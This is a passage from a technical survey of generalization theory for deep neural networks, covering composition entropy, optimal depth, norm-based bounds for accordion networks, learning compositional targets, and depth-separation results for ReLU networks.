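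Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It stayed below 1 and followed test error closely enough to estimate how fast the error falls with more data. Depth affects the bound only through P, so it doesn't gain a factor with each layer. However, the bound doesn't capture the effects of width or training algorithm, and they describe its rigour as promising but not settled.

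### The entropy of compositions

Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, ask how much added depth weakens the bounds when everything else about a network stays fixed. In their model, the input and all hidden vectors belong to one space of states. A network applies at most k hidden layers, each a map from that space to itself chosen from the same class F, and then an output layer. Sonoda and colleagues proved their results for any such layers, not only ReLU layers, and checked every statement in the proof assistant Lean.

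Let N_k(ε) be the covering number of the set of all compositions of at most k layers. It counts, roughly, how many different maps the layers can produce at resolution ε. If the output layer doesn't amplify differences between hidden states too much, the Rademacher complexity of the networks is at most

(complexity of the output layer) + (C/√n) · ∫ √(ln N_k(ε)) dε.

The constant C depends on the output layer but not on k, and the integral runs over all resolutions up to the diameter of the set. Depth therefore raises the estimation error only by creating new compositions that are distinguishable on the sample. This applies to the gap and, once we add the approximation and optimization errors, to the test error.

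The telescoping argument gives a general limit on that number, which Sonoda and colleagues call the layerwise covering bound:

N_k(ε) ≤ 1 + k · N_F( ε/(1 + Λ + … + Λ^(k−1)) )^k,

where N_F is the covering number of a single layer. For layers with p parameters, the contribution of depth is at most of order √(kp·log k)/√n if Λ is at most 1, and k√p/√n if Λ is larger.

The older bounds contain an exponential factor because they let the hidden vectors grow without limit. If each layer can double the length of a vector, 16 layers can multiply it by 65,536, and the integral must cover that whole range. Clipping or normalising the hidden vectors keeps the range fixed and removes the factor, unless the class of single layers is too rich to describe with finitely many parameters.

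The number of compositions may also be far below the general limit. Sonoda and colleagues identify five mechanisms that determine how fast this number grows. The table assumes bounded states and, in the last row, layers that write a fixed number of parameters.

| Mechanism | Example | Growth of entropy with k | Depth's contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | x/4 and (x + 3)/4 on the unit interval | none beyond a certain depth | 1/√n |
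| Equicontinuity | rotations of a circle | none beyond a certain depth | 1/√n |
| Nilpotent control | small shifts to the right | log k | √(log k/n) |
| Separation | expand one region and reset the rest | k | √(k/n) |
| Expansion with memory | write a number, then magnify all stored numbers | k² | k/√n |

When each layer is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distances between its inputs, the earliest layers soon stop mattering as depth grows. Sonoda and colleagues counted the compositions of x/4 and (x + 3)/4 that differ by more than 0.01 and found 31 at both depth 4 and depth 9. The drawback is that after five such layers the output varies by less than 0.001 over all possible inputs. More layers can matter when the contraction is weaker. At the same resolution, their formula gives a limit of 4 layers if each shrinks distances to a quarter, but 528 if each shrinks them by only 1%.

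Equicontinuity means that one limit on sensitivity holds for compositions of every length. It holds automatically if no layer expands distances and the space of states is compact. For example, a composition of rotations of the plane is another rotation, so 180 balls with a radius of one degree cover them all at any depth. In general, though, the number of balls needed can be enormous even if it doesn't depend on depth. There are about as many non-expanding maps of a cube as Lipschitz functions, so their entropy grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

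Nilpotent control applies when the order of the layers has little or no effect. Shifting right by 1/10 and then by 1/(10√2) gives the same result as shifting in the reverse order, so only the number of shifts of each size matters. There are (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 combinations of at most k shifts, instead of roughly 2^(k+1) ordered sequences. Certain triangular matrices also qualify, although their order matters slightly. On a bounded interval, clipping eventually stops the growth in the shift example too.

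Two ReLU maps of the unit interval illustrate separation. The first stretches the middle of the interval from 0 to 1/4 over the whole unit interval and sends every point above 1/4 to 3/8. The second does the same with the interval from 3/4 to 1 and sends every point below 3/4 to 5/8. For any sequence of k such maps, some input ends at 1/2 under that sequence but at 3/8 or 5/8 under every other sequence of the same length, so all 2^k sequences give distinguishable functions.

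Expansion alone can't do more than this, because later layers may erase earlier differences. With memory, the differences add up. Suppose each round writes one number to a list and then doubles every number in it. After ten rounds, the newest number has been doubled once and the oldest ten times. At a fixed resolution, doubling makes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 more binary digits of the stored numbers readable. After k rounds, this total grows like k², so the general limit for expanding layers has the right order.

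Sonoda and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, so the upper bounds are not just loose estimates when the lower bound's condition holds, which is that the output layer can distinguish the hidden states on the training sample. If the number of clearly different compositions grows exponentially with k, the complexity is at least of order √(k/n). If it grows like a power of k, the complexity is at least of order √(log k/n). The theorem applies to the whole class of networks and doesn't show that every training method produces this error.

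The condition about the sample can make a large difference. In a simple model of step-by-step reasoning, each step names one of three symbols. The step deletes that symbol if it comes first on a scratchpad, and otherwise fills the whole pad with it. There are 3^k programs of k steps, but each succeeds only on inputs that begin with its own sequence. On a sample of n inputs, therefore, at most n programs of each length can be told apart from programs that always give the same result. Depth adds a term of √(log k/n) to the bound, even though the number of different programs over all possible inputs grows exponentially with k.

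### How deep a network should be

The best depth, which Sonoda and colleagues write as k*(n), comes from balancing this cost against the approximation error. If the approximation error falls like e^(−αk) and depth costs at most a logarithm, k*(n) is about ln n/(2α). If the approximation error falls like k^(−β) and the estimation error grows like √(k^γ/n), then

k*(n) = n^(1/(2β+γ)), and the total error falls as n^(−β/(2β+γ)).

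The next table gives the depth at which the two errors are equal, with all constants set to one.

| Approximation error | Estimation error | k* for n = 1,000 | k* for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3/4)^k | √(ln k/n) | 11 | 22 |
| (3/4)^k | √(k/n) | 8 | 19 |
| 1/k² | √(ln k/n) | 5 | 24 |
| 1/k² | √(k/n) | 4 | 16 |

More data justify more layers in every row, but the effect of going too deep varies. If the depth penalty is logarithmic or constant, k* is essentially a threshold, and extra layers beyond it barely worsen the bound. If the penalty grows like √k, a network can be too deep. Sonoda and colleagues place ordinary ReLU networks learning smooth functions in this second group. Since k* minimises an upper bound with unspecified constants, it shows how the best depth should grow with the data, but not how many layers to use in practice.

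The theory compares networks with more and fewer copies of the same kind of layer. This suits methods that repeat a step, such as iterative solvers, where the designer must decide when to stop. It doesn't show whether a deep network beats a shallower but wider one. Width affects the number of parameters per layer, the approximation error and possibly the output layer, and Sonoda and colleagues leave choosing depth and width together to others. The theory also takes the approximation error as given, so the case for depth still requires a target for which this error falls quickly as layers are added.

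### Keeping the stretch near one

If each layer multiplies distances by only slightly more than 1, the exponential factor never builds up. Two recent results use this idea, one for networks near their random starting weights and the other for networks that add a small correction at each layer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, study very wide networks that gradient descent changes only slightly. Near the starting weights, such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel. Li and colleagues assume that this linear approximation can separate the two classes by a margin γ. For k hidden layers, they prove that the expected loss on new data is at most of order

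k⁶/(nγ²),

apart from logarithms. An earlier result for smooth activations had a factor of e^(O(k)) in place of k⁶. The improvement comes from tracking which ReLU units switch on or off during training. Few of them do, so the network's Lipschitz constant near the starting weights grows only like k², up to logarithms.

This result covers the test error of the network that gradient descent actually finds, which most of the other bounds don't. But going from 4 to 16 hidden layers still multiplies the bound by 4,096 if γ stays the same. If the exponential factor were simply e^k, k⁶ would be smaller only beyond about 17 layers. The theorem also requires a width of order k^16/γ^8, which for k = 4 and γ = 0.1 is about 4 × 10^17 units per layer, constants aside. A network that stays this close to its starting weights hardly learns new features, so it loses the advantage that networks have over kernel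 methods.

Huang, Sun and Wu (*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, 2026) obtain a bound for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They multiply each correction by T/k, where k is the number of layers and T is fixed. If an unscaled correction stretches distances by at most a factor c, each layer stretches them by at most 1 + cT/k, and the whole network by at most (1 + cT/k)^k. With cT = 1, this limit is 2.44 for 4 layers and 2.64 for 16, and it never exceeds e, about 2.72, at any depth.

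The leading term of their bound on the gap falls as 1/√n and doesn't depend on the number of layers. An earlier analysis that also covered the limit of infinitely many layers gave only a rate of n^(−1/4). But the new bound includes a factor of e^(2TB²) for ReLU networks, where B limits the size of the parameters. With T = 1, this factor is about 7 for B = 1, 3,000 for B = 2 and 66 million for B = 3. An ordinary residual network adds its corrections at full size, which corresponds to T = k, so its bound again grows exponentially with depth.

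## Learning compositions with small norms and small Lipschitz constants

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem shows that sparse networks can learn compositional targets at good rates, but the networks people train aren't sparse. Norm-based bounds cover networks of any width, but most grow too fast with depth to show that a composition is easy to learn. Jacot and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring each piece of a deep network with the F1 norm and combining these measurements using the pieces' Lipschitz constants.

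### Accordion networks

An accordion network is a chain of shallow networks, f_k(… f₂(f₁(x)) …). Each subnetwork has one hidden layer, which may be extremely wide, but passes only a short vector to the next. In the experiments, the hidden layers had 900 units and the vectors between them had 100 coordinates.

This is close to an ordinary fully connected network. No nonlinearity separates the output matrix of one subnetwork from the input matrix of the next, so their product acts as a single weight matrix, whose rank is at most the length of the short vector. Conversely, one can split any low-rank weight matrix into two such factors. With an even split, the sum of squared weights in each factor equals the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its principal directions. Weight decay on the two factors therefore pushes their product towards transmitting only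 a few directions.

Let γᵢ be the F1 norm of subnetwork i, Lᵢ its Lipschitz constant, and dᵢ₋₁ and dᵢ the numbers of coordinates it receives and passes on. The complexity of the whole network is

R = (L₁ · L₂ · … · L_k) · [ (γ₁/L₁)·√(d₀ + d₁) + … + (γ_k/L_k)·√(d_{k−1} + d_k) ].

If inputs have length at most r and outputs have length at most B, then with high probability every such network satisfies

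√Test ≤ √Train + 14.6·√(B·r·R/√n),

apart from smaller terms. This limits the gap between the square roots of the two errors. When the training error is zero, the test error itself is at most about 213·B·r·R/√n.

The factors in R come from the sampling argument for shallow networks. Replacing subnetwork i with an average of mᵢ of its units, drawn at random, causes an error of about γᵢ/√mᵢ times the length of the subnetwork's input vector, which is at most r·L₁·…·Lᵢ₋₁ (if zero maps to zero). By the telescoping argument, the later subnetworks stretch this error by at most Lᵢ₊₁·…·L_k. The error in the final output is then about aᵢ/√mᵢ, where aᵢ = r·(L₁·…·L_k)·γᵢ/Lᵢ. Describing one sampled unit takes dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ numbers, for its incoming and outgoing weights. The inner width, which is the original number of units, does not enter the calculation.

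We still have to choose the number of units mᵢ to sample from each subnetwork. The random errors in different subnetworks are independent, so their squares add up to Σ aᵢ²/mᵢ. The best choice of mᵢ keeps this sum below ε² using about (rR/ε)² numbers, which is the metric entropy up to constants and logarithms. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's proof adds the errors instead of their squares, so their bound grows at least as fast as depth to the power 3/2.

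Ten subnetworks with γ = 5, L = 1 and 10 coordinates at every junction have R = 224, and twenty have R = 447. R grows linearly here because no subnetwork stretches distances. If each of the ten had L = 2 instead, R would be about 114,000, because R grows exponentially with the number of subnetworks when every one stretches its input.

### Compositions and unknown symmetries

Suppose the target is itself a chain of parts with bounded Lipschitz constants. A part takes d variables and has s derivatives, bounded in mean square. The entropies of the parts add up, and at fine resolution the largest one dominates. As in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, only the hardest part, here the one with the largest ratio d/s, therefore sets the rate. If the training error is low enough, the squared test error is of order

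n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

with d and s taken from that part. This describes how many examples such targets require, whatever the method.

To reach nearly this rate with a network, Jacot and colleagues minimise the training error plus λ·R. They prove that an infinitely wide accordion network at the global minimum has a squared test error of order

n^(−2/(2+q)),

where q is the largest value of (d + 3)/s among the parts, or 2 if that is larger. The extra 3 comes from the approximation results for shallow networks. The network must have at least as many subnetworks as the target has parts, and enough coordinates at each junction. But nobody has to supply the smoothness of the parts or a sparse layout, and the proof sets λ to 1/√n whatever the target. This is a stronger form of adaptation than in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, where the right number of nonzero weights depends on the target.

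One disadvantage is that the guaranteed rate is never faster than 1/√n, while sparse networks approach an error of 1/n on very smooth targets. This may be a basic limit of measuring networks by their norms. The limit probably matters little in practice, since few real tasks are easy enough for the faster rates.

A composition h(g(x)) can also express a symmetry. If rotating the input never changes the target's value, the target depends only on the input's length, so g(x) can be the squared length ‖x‖² and h a function of one variable. For other symmetries, g maps all inputs related by the symmetry to the same point. Someone who knows the symmetry can compute g directly and learn only h. Otherwise the network has to learn both from the same examples. A shallow network can do this when the target ignores movement along certain directions, because g is then a linear projection, but rotations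 need a nonlinear g.

With 100 inputs, ‖x‖² is a sum of 100 squares, each with an F1 norm of about 4 on the unit ball, so g has a norm of only about 400. If h has two derivatives, the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/2), and halving the error takes 4 times as much data. For an arbitrary function of 100 variables with two derivatives, the minimax rate is n^(−1/26), and halving the error takes 67 million times as much. The minimax rate describes the worst function of this smoothness, so it doesn't show that a shallow network would do this badly on rotation-invariant targets.

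A target can also discard variables in stages. Suppose five parts read 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 variables and have 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 derivatives. The later parts can be rougher because they read fewer variables. The ratio d/s is 2 for every part, so the formula for compositions gives n^(−1/2). The guarantee for accordion networks is n^(−4/11) because of the extra 3, so halving the error takes 6.7 times as much data. If the target were treated as a single function of 64 variables with two derivatives, halving the error would take 131,000 times as much.

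Researchers disagree about whether deep networks learn symmetries. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) concludes that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their architecture. In its experiments on rotated MNIST digits, the training data included some classes at only some orientations. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all failed to generalise to the missing orientations. The paper's theory treats infinitely wide networks as kernel methods, which don't learn features, but the finite-width networks in the experiments also failed.

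The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Jacot and colleagues' theorem assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so training covers the same range of orientations as the test. Learning the symmetry then reduces the number of examples needed. The theorem doesn't imply that a network will apply a symmetry present in one class to another class at orientations missing from that class's training data.

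### From 15 inputs to 3

The main synthetic task in Jacot and colleagues' experiments has 15 inputs. A map g reduces them to 3 numbers, and a map h turns those into 20 outputs. In one version, g has 8 derivatives and h has 2. The composition then has only 2 derivatives in general, so treating it as one function of 15 variables gives an exponent of 4/19, or about 0.21.

The theorem for accordion networks gives (15 + 3)/8 = 2.25 for g and (3 + 3)/2 = 3 for h. The larger value sets the rate, so the exponent is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The formula that best fits the measured learning curves gives 0.5. It takes the smallest of 1/2, 2s/(2s + 15) for g and 2s/(2s + 3) for h, where s is the number of derivatives each map has.

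The table adds two other combinations of smoothness. Each cell shows the exponent and how many times more data it takes to cut the squared error tenfold.

| Derivatives of g | Derivatives of h | Treated as one function | Guaranteed by the theorem | Best-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.21: 56,000 times | 0.40: 320 times | 0.50: 100 times |
| 2 | 8 | 0.21: 56,000 times | 0.18: 320,000 times | 0.21: 56,000 times |
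| 9 | 10 | 0.55: 68 times | 0.50: 100 times | 0.50: 100 times |

The composition helps a great deal in the first row, where the rough map comes after the reduction to 3 numbers. It doesn't help in the second row, where the rough map takes all 15 inputs. In the third row, the target is so smooth that it's easy to learn without using the composition.

The exponent of 0.21 somewhat understates how well methods that ignore the composition can do, because Stone's rate assumes noisy outputs, while the theorem and the simulations both use exact ones. With exact outputs, local interpolation can reach a rate of n^(−2s/d), which is n^(−4/15) in the first row. Even at that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes about 5,600 times as much data.

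### Measured learning curves

For these simulations, Jacot and colleagues drew g and h from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and varied the smoothness of each function from 0.5 to 10. They trained four models on between 100 and 50,000 examples: a kernel method, a shallow network with 50,000 hidden units, a 12-layer fully connected network with 500 units per layer, and a 12-layer accordion network.

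On some of the compositional tasks, test error fell faster with more data for both deep networks than for the kernel method and the shallow network. The advantage over the shallow network was largest when g was smooth and h was rough, as the theory predicts. The shallow network had several times as many units as either deep network, so a shortage of units can't explain its slower improvement. These results support the mechanism, but the data were designed to be compositional, so the results don't show that natural data have this structure.

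The weight matrices also suggest that the networks learned the reduction. In networks trained on 10,000 examples, a few singular values stood out from the rest, and their number reflected the true number of intermediate variables. With 200 examples, the pattern was less clear.

The formula that best fits the measured exponents includes the limit of 1/2 but not the extra 3. This suggests that the 3 is an artefact of the proof and that the 1/2 may be real, but Jacot and colleagues say the measurements are too noisy to settle this.

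They also computed their bound for the trained networks. Its slope roughly matched that of the test error, but the bound was about 10^7 times larger than the test error. At a rate of n^(−1/2), the bound would need about 10^14 times as many examples to fall to the measured error. The constant of 213 explains only a small part of the excess. The bound may help predict how fast error falls with more data, but it can't guarantee that a particular network has low test error.

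The real-data tests used MNIST and WESAD, a set of recordings from wearable sensors on 15 people. The WESAD task was to distinguish stress from a neutral state using the wrist sensor, with 100,000 training and 36,482 test examples. These tests compared the accordion network's test error with the bound. The real tasks have no known g and h, so they can't be used to check the predicted exponents, as the synthetic tasks can.

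### Norm products and surplus layers

Products of weight norms are easier to compute than the true Lipschitz constants in R, but using them instead can worsen the rate. Even a shallow network can have a norm product far above its Lipschitz constant. For example, the distance from x to the nearest multiple of 1/100 has Lipschitz constant 1, but a shallow network representing it on the unit interval needs a norm product of at least about 400, because the function has roughly 200 kinks there.

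Similarly, as a shallow network approximates a rough part more and more closely, its Lipschitz constant can stay bounded while its F1 norm, and with it the available bound on its norm product, grows without limit. Each term in R contains the F1 norm of only one subnetwork, so the large norms are added rather than multiplied, as they are in the version with norm products.

One example is the tree of Lipschitz functions that combines 64 inputs in pairs over six levels. Approximating a two-variable Lipschitz function to within ε may take an F1 norm of order ε^(−3/2), which is about 32 at ε = 0.1. Over six levels, the norms add up to about 190 but multiply to 10^9. Jacot and colleagues note that their theorem extends to such graphs of functions, where d is the total number of variables that a part takes as input. The guaranteed rate is then n^(−2/7), so halving the error takes 11 times as much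 data. A bound that multiplies the norms instead of adding them gives n^(−1/11), so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much. The two bounds give the same rate if at most one part is rough.

A comparison with earlier bounds supports this. When g and h both had two derivatives, only the bound based on Lipschitz constants appeared to decrease with more data. The version with norm products and all the older bounds increased, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for other norm-based bounds. But the trends were noisy, and each Lipschitz constant was estimated by the largest slope at 100 random points, which can underestimate the true value but not overestimate it. Using more points made little difference.

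True Lipschitz constants are hard to penalise directly, so the experiments used only ordinary weight decay, which was enough to produce the good learning curves. One possible reason is that a network with a large Lipschitz constant is very sensitive to small changes in its weights, so training with large steps may be unable to settle on such a network. This explanation is heuristic and isn't part of the theorem.

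If a network has more layers than the target needs, each surplus subnetwork can copy its input, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Copying d coordinates takes 2d units and an F1 norm of 2d, so it increases the accordion bound least where the fewest coordinates pass through. In the 15-to-3 task, that is after g, where each surplus subnetwork adds 6·√6, or about 15, to the sum in R, and ten of them add about 150.

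The bound therefore grows linearly with surplus depth. Golowich and colleagues' bound with √D, where D is the depth, grows much faster because it contains the product of the Frobenius norms. Each surplus subnetwork that copies three coordinates multiplies this product by at least 3, so ten of them multiply it by at least 59,049.

In a residual network, a surplus layer copies its input exactly when its correction is set to zero, so adding such layers need not increase the bound on the generalisation gap. This doesn't show that extra depth reduces the bound.

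### Infinite width and the global minimum

The accordion theorem assumes infinite width because one step of the proof is missing for finite networks. Bach showed that a finite shallow network can approximate a function of bounded F1 norm while keeping the norm under control. Jacot and colleagues couldn't prove that it can also keep the Lipschitz constant under control, though they expect someone will.

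Huang and colleagues' theorem for networks with a Frobenius norm product of at most K applies at any finite width above a threshold that depends on K. But the product of norms again makes the rate much worse. For the 64-input tree of Lipschitz functions, their formula gives 24 hidden layers and an error of order K^(−1/36), so halving the error takes a norm product 2^36 (about 69 billion) times as large. For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 64 variables, the error is of order K^(−1/481). The compositional structure still helps greatly, but bounds on the gap grow in proportion to K, so neither guarantee is useful in practice.

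A more precise account of finite width comes from Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*. Start with an infinitely wide deep network that fits the target exactly, and draw mᵢ units at random for each layer i. With the best choice of sampling distributions, the expected error is

B₁²/m₁ + B₂²/m₂ + … + B_k²/m_k,

plus terms that shrink with the square of the width. Here Bᵢ² is the variance among the units of layer i, weighted by how strongly the final loss reacts to errors in that layer. Five layers with Bᵢ² = 10 and 1,000 units each would have an expected error of about 0.05.

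Welper proves that this is an equality, not just an upper bound, so it shows which layers most need extra units. It also leads to a rule for the best sampling distribution, under which almost all units in a layer contribute about equally to the error. This could help decide where to add or remove units. However, the result concerns approximation error and doesn't show that sampling preserves the Lipschitz constants.

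The other assumption, that training finds the global minimum, is harder to remove. Minimising the training error with an F1 penalty is NP-hard even for shallow networks. A network whose penalised error is within a constant factor of the minimum would be enough for the accordion theorem, but finding one should still be hard in general.

A possible way forward is to use a complexity measure that behaves better under optimisation. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, measures a function's complexity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates a circuit needs to compute it to within ε. If this number grows like ε^(−c), counting the circuits gives a squared test error of about n^(−2/(2+c)). The exponent of 0.095 measured for language models would correspond to a c of about 19.

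When c is above 2, the functions that small circuits can approximate form a nearly convex set, so small circuits can also approximate their averages. To compute such an average, one can sample the functions and use many crude circuits and only a few precise ones. The precise circuits make up most of the total size, so averaging many functions takes a circuit only a constant factor larger than computing one.

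Jacot connects these circuits to residual networks through a new complexity measure, which weights each connection by how much it affects the output. If the measure is R, one can delete all but about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by at most ε, regardless of the network's width and depth. Making R small therefore favours functions that small circuits can compute. But in the worst case, the number of gates in the resulting circuit may be as large as the square of the minimum needed, for example a million gates when a thousand would be enough.

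For shallow networks, convexity of the norm was important in proofs that gradient training converges to a global minimum. Jacot hopes to prove something similar for deep residual networks, but the measure that gives the circuit bounds isn't exactly convex and is hard to differentiate. A simpler version is convex, but it doesn't yet have the same guarantees.

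## Functions that deeper networks can learn from fewer examples

The bounds for accordion networks show that deep networks can learn some compositions from a moderate number of examples, but not that shallow networks would need more. Showing that requires a depth separation, meaning a target for which shallower networks provably need many more units or examples than deep ones. Theorists first proved separations in the number of units, then one in the number of examples in 2024. A paper from July 2026 questions how much of the 2024 separation comes from depth itself.

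### Separations in size

The tent function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives two teeth, each half as wide. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so L applications produce a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth. A network with three units per hidden layer that applies the function twenty times produces 524,288 teeth.

Adding units to a single layer increases the number of linear pieces much more slowly than adding layers can. Telgarsky pointed out in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) that the sum of two piecewise linear functions with p and q pieces has at most about p + q pieces, while their composition can have p·q. A shallow network needs about one unit per kink, so it needs over a million units to reproduce the twenty copies exactly.

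Approximating the sawtooth is no easier. A function with few pieces crosses the height 1/2 only a few times, so it lies on the wrong side of that height for nearly half of the sawtooth's swings. Telgarsky (2016) used this in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* to prove that, for every whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a network with 20 layers needs more than a million units to match it that closely.

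One extra layer can reduce the width a network needs from exponential to polynomial in the number of inputs, d. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed this with a function that depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector. A depth-3 network can approximate the squares of the coordinates in its first hidden layer, then add them up and apply a function of one variable in its second. This takes a width of order d^(19/4). A depth-2 network's mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d, however large its weights are.

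The proof compares the frequencies in a shallow network with those in the target function. Each unit of a shallow network varies along only one direction, so all its frequencies lie on one line through the origin. Weighting by the input distribution widens this line into a tube. Far from the origin, the tubes of k units cover at most a fraction of about k·e^(−d) of all directions, where d is the input dimension. A rapidly oscillating function of the input's length has frequencies spread equally over all directions, so a shallow network needs exponentially many units to cover them.

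*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gave a simpler proof for functions of the inner product of two unit vectors. The proof assumes that the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large.

These constructions stop at depth 3. According to *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020), if a polynomially wide network of any fixed depth can approximate a function that depends only on the input vector's length, then so can one of depth 3, provided the input distribution's density also depends only on that length. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) presents an exponential hierarchy of depths for ReLU networks, whereas earlier work had not shown an exponential gap between any two fixed depths of 3 or more.

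All these theorems are about the number of units, from which we can't infer the number of examples needed if the width is unlimited. By Bach's bound, a shallow learner that keeps the F1 norm small can use as many units as necessary, so exponential width is a problem only for memory and computing time. To show that a shallow learner needs more examples, we have to show that keeping the weights small leads it to the wrong function.

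### Two learners with unlimited width

Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, did this with a measure called representation cost. Among all depth-D ReLU networks that compute a function f, whatever their width, take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and offsets. The representation cost R_D(f) is that sum divided by D. Training with weight decay therefore amounts to minimising

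Train(f) + λ · R_D(f),

as *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) explains for shallow networks. At depth 2, the representation cost is essentially the F1 norm.

The sampling argument for small-norm networks connects this cost to the earlier separations. From a shallow network with cost R₂, one can draw about 3R₂²/ε² units that reproduce it to a root-mean-square error of ε. So if approximating a target at depth 2 takes exponentially many units, any depth-2 network that approximates it must have an exponentially large R₂. A depth-3 network with polynomially many units and polynomially large weights has a polynomial R₃. But R₂ and R₃ measure different kinds of network, so comparing them doesn't show which needs fewer examples.

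Parkinson and colleagues therefore compare two learners, Alice and Bob, who see the same n examples. Alice uses depth 2 and Bob uses depth 3, both with unlimited width. The inputs are two random unit vectors u and v with d coordinates each, and the target is

f(u, v) = ψ(√d · u·v),

where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The factor √d compensates for the inner product of two random unit vectors, which is typically about 1/√d.

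Alice may return any depth-2 network that no other depth-2 network beats on both training error and R₂, which covers every setting of weight decay. Among these, she may choose the one with the lowest test error, although no real learner could identify it. Bob can't use test error to choose his network. To reach a test error of ε, he takes the network with the smallest R₃ among those with training error at most ε/4.

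For large enough d, Alice's expected test error is at least 0.0001 unless she has at least 2^(cd) examples, where c is a positive constant. Bob's test error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once he has on the order of

d^15 · ln(1/δ) / ε²

examples.

Alice fails because a shallow network can memorise the examples with a smaller R₂ than it needs to represent the target. Random points on the two spheres are usually far apart, so a shallow network can fit each of them separately. With probability at least 1/2, some shallow network fits all n examples exactly with an R₂ of at most 32√2 · n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which for large d grows only slightly faster than n. Alice's network can't have a larger R₂ than this, because she would then have chosen the memorising network instead. But every shallow network close to the target has an exponentially large R₂. With fewer than exponentially many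 examples, the R₂ of her network is too small for it to be close to the target.

Bob's calculation is more familiar. Some depth-3 network approximates the target with R₃ of order d^(5/2), so the R₃ of the network he picks is no larger than that. A norm-based bound by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro limits the gap between training and test error to the order of R₃³/√n, which here is d^(15/2)/√n. Setting this equal to ε gives n of order d^15/ε².

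The separation is exponential, but if c and all the other constants were 1, 2^d would overtake d^15 only at d = 100, before counting the factor 1/ε². The minimum error that the theorem guarantees for Alice is also tiny. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of about 0.23 on this target, and the theorem allows her to remove more than 99.9% of it. Parkinson and colleagues say that both bounds are loose and that a larger lower bound on Alice's error is possible.

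### No reverse case

Parkinson and colleagues also prove that depth-3 networks need at most polynomially more examples than depth-2 networks. Suppose Alice can learn a target on these inputs from m examples. Her network's weight norm is no larger than that needed to memorise m examples, so a shallow network with a small norm can approximate the target. Adding a layer that copies its input turns this into a depth-3 network that also has a small norm, so Bob can learn the target too. The targets that depth-2 networks can learn from polynomially many examples are therefore a strict subset of those that depth-3 networks can.

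The number of examples in Bob's guarantee is polynomial in Alice's sample size, but it can be very large. In high dimensions, it grows roughly as the sixth power of her sample size. If 1,000 examples are enough for her, the formula gives him about 10^18 before dividing by ε². Shallow networks could still need far fewer examples than this on particular tasks.

We can also conclude less about ordinary problems from this separation because the target gets steeper as d grows, with a Lipschitz constant that grows like d^(3/2). In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) proved a separation in network size for a target whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded inside the unit ball. Depth-3 networks of polynomial size can approximate this target to any accuracy, while a depth-2 network needs exponential width or exponentially large weights to get an error below 0.05.

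The inputs in that example cluster around exponentially many separate points. Safran and colleagues cite a result by Hsu and others that shallow networks of polynomial width can approximate every function with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube. This suggests that such an unusual input distribution is necessary. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether the deeper networks can learn some target with a bounded Lipschitz constant from far fewer examples than the shallower ones.

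### A norm that counts rescaling

In a network of depth D with no offsets, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^D but multiplies the representation cost, measured by the sum of squared weights, by only 4. At depth 10, for example, the output becomes 1,024 times as large. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, ask what depth contributes once this effect is removed.

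Their norm repeats the construction of the F1 norm at every layer. The depth-2 ball is the convex hull of single ReLU units and their negatives, here with inner weights w of length at most 1 and offsets b between −1 and 1. Applying ReLU to the members of this ball and taking the convex hull again gives the depth-3 ball, and each further layer repeats this step. At every depth, a function's norm is the smallest factor by which the ball must be scaled to contain it. The norm of the function computed by a depth-D network is at most the network's path norm, which is calculated from the absolute values of its weights. Doubling every weight multiplies both the path norm and the network's output by 2^D.

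For functions of one variable on the interval from −1 to 1, depth then hardly matters. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that

(norm at depth D) ≤ (norm at depth 2) ≤ 2 · (norm at depth D)

for every D. They call this depth saturation.

The proof tracks how much a function's slope changes in total. ReLU replaces the function's negative values with zero, which adds a kink at each end of a negative stretch. If the function falls through zero with slope −3 and returns with slope 2, these two kinks change the slope by a total of 5. But the original slope must have changed by at least 5 between those points, and ReLU removes those changes. So ReLU never increases the total, provided the total also includes the function's values and slopes at the ends of the interval. This total is at most 2 for the linear functions w·x + b inside the first layer's units. Neither ReLU nor averaging can raise it, so it is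 at most 2 at every depth. The total is also an upper limit on the depth-2 norm.

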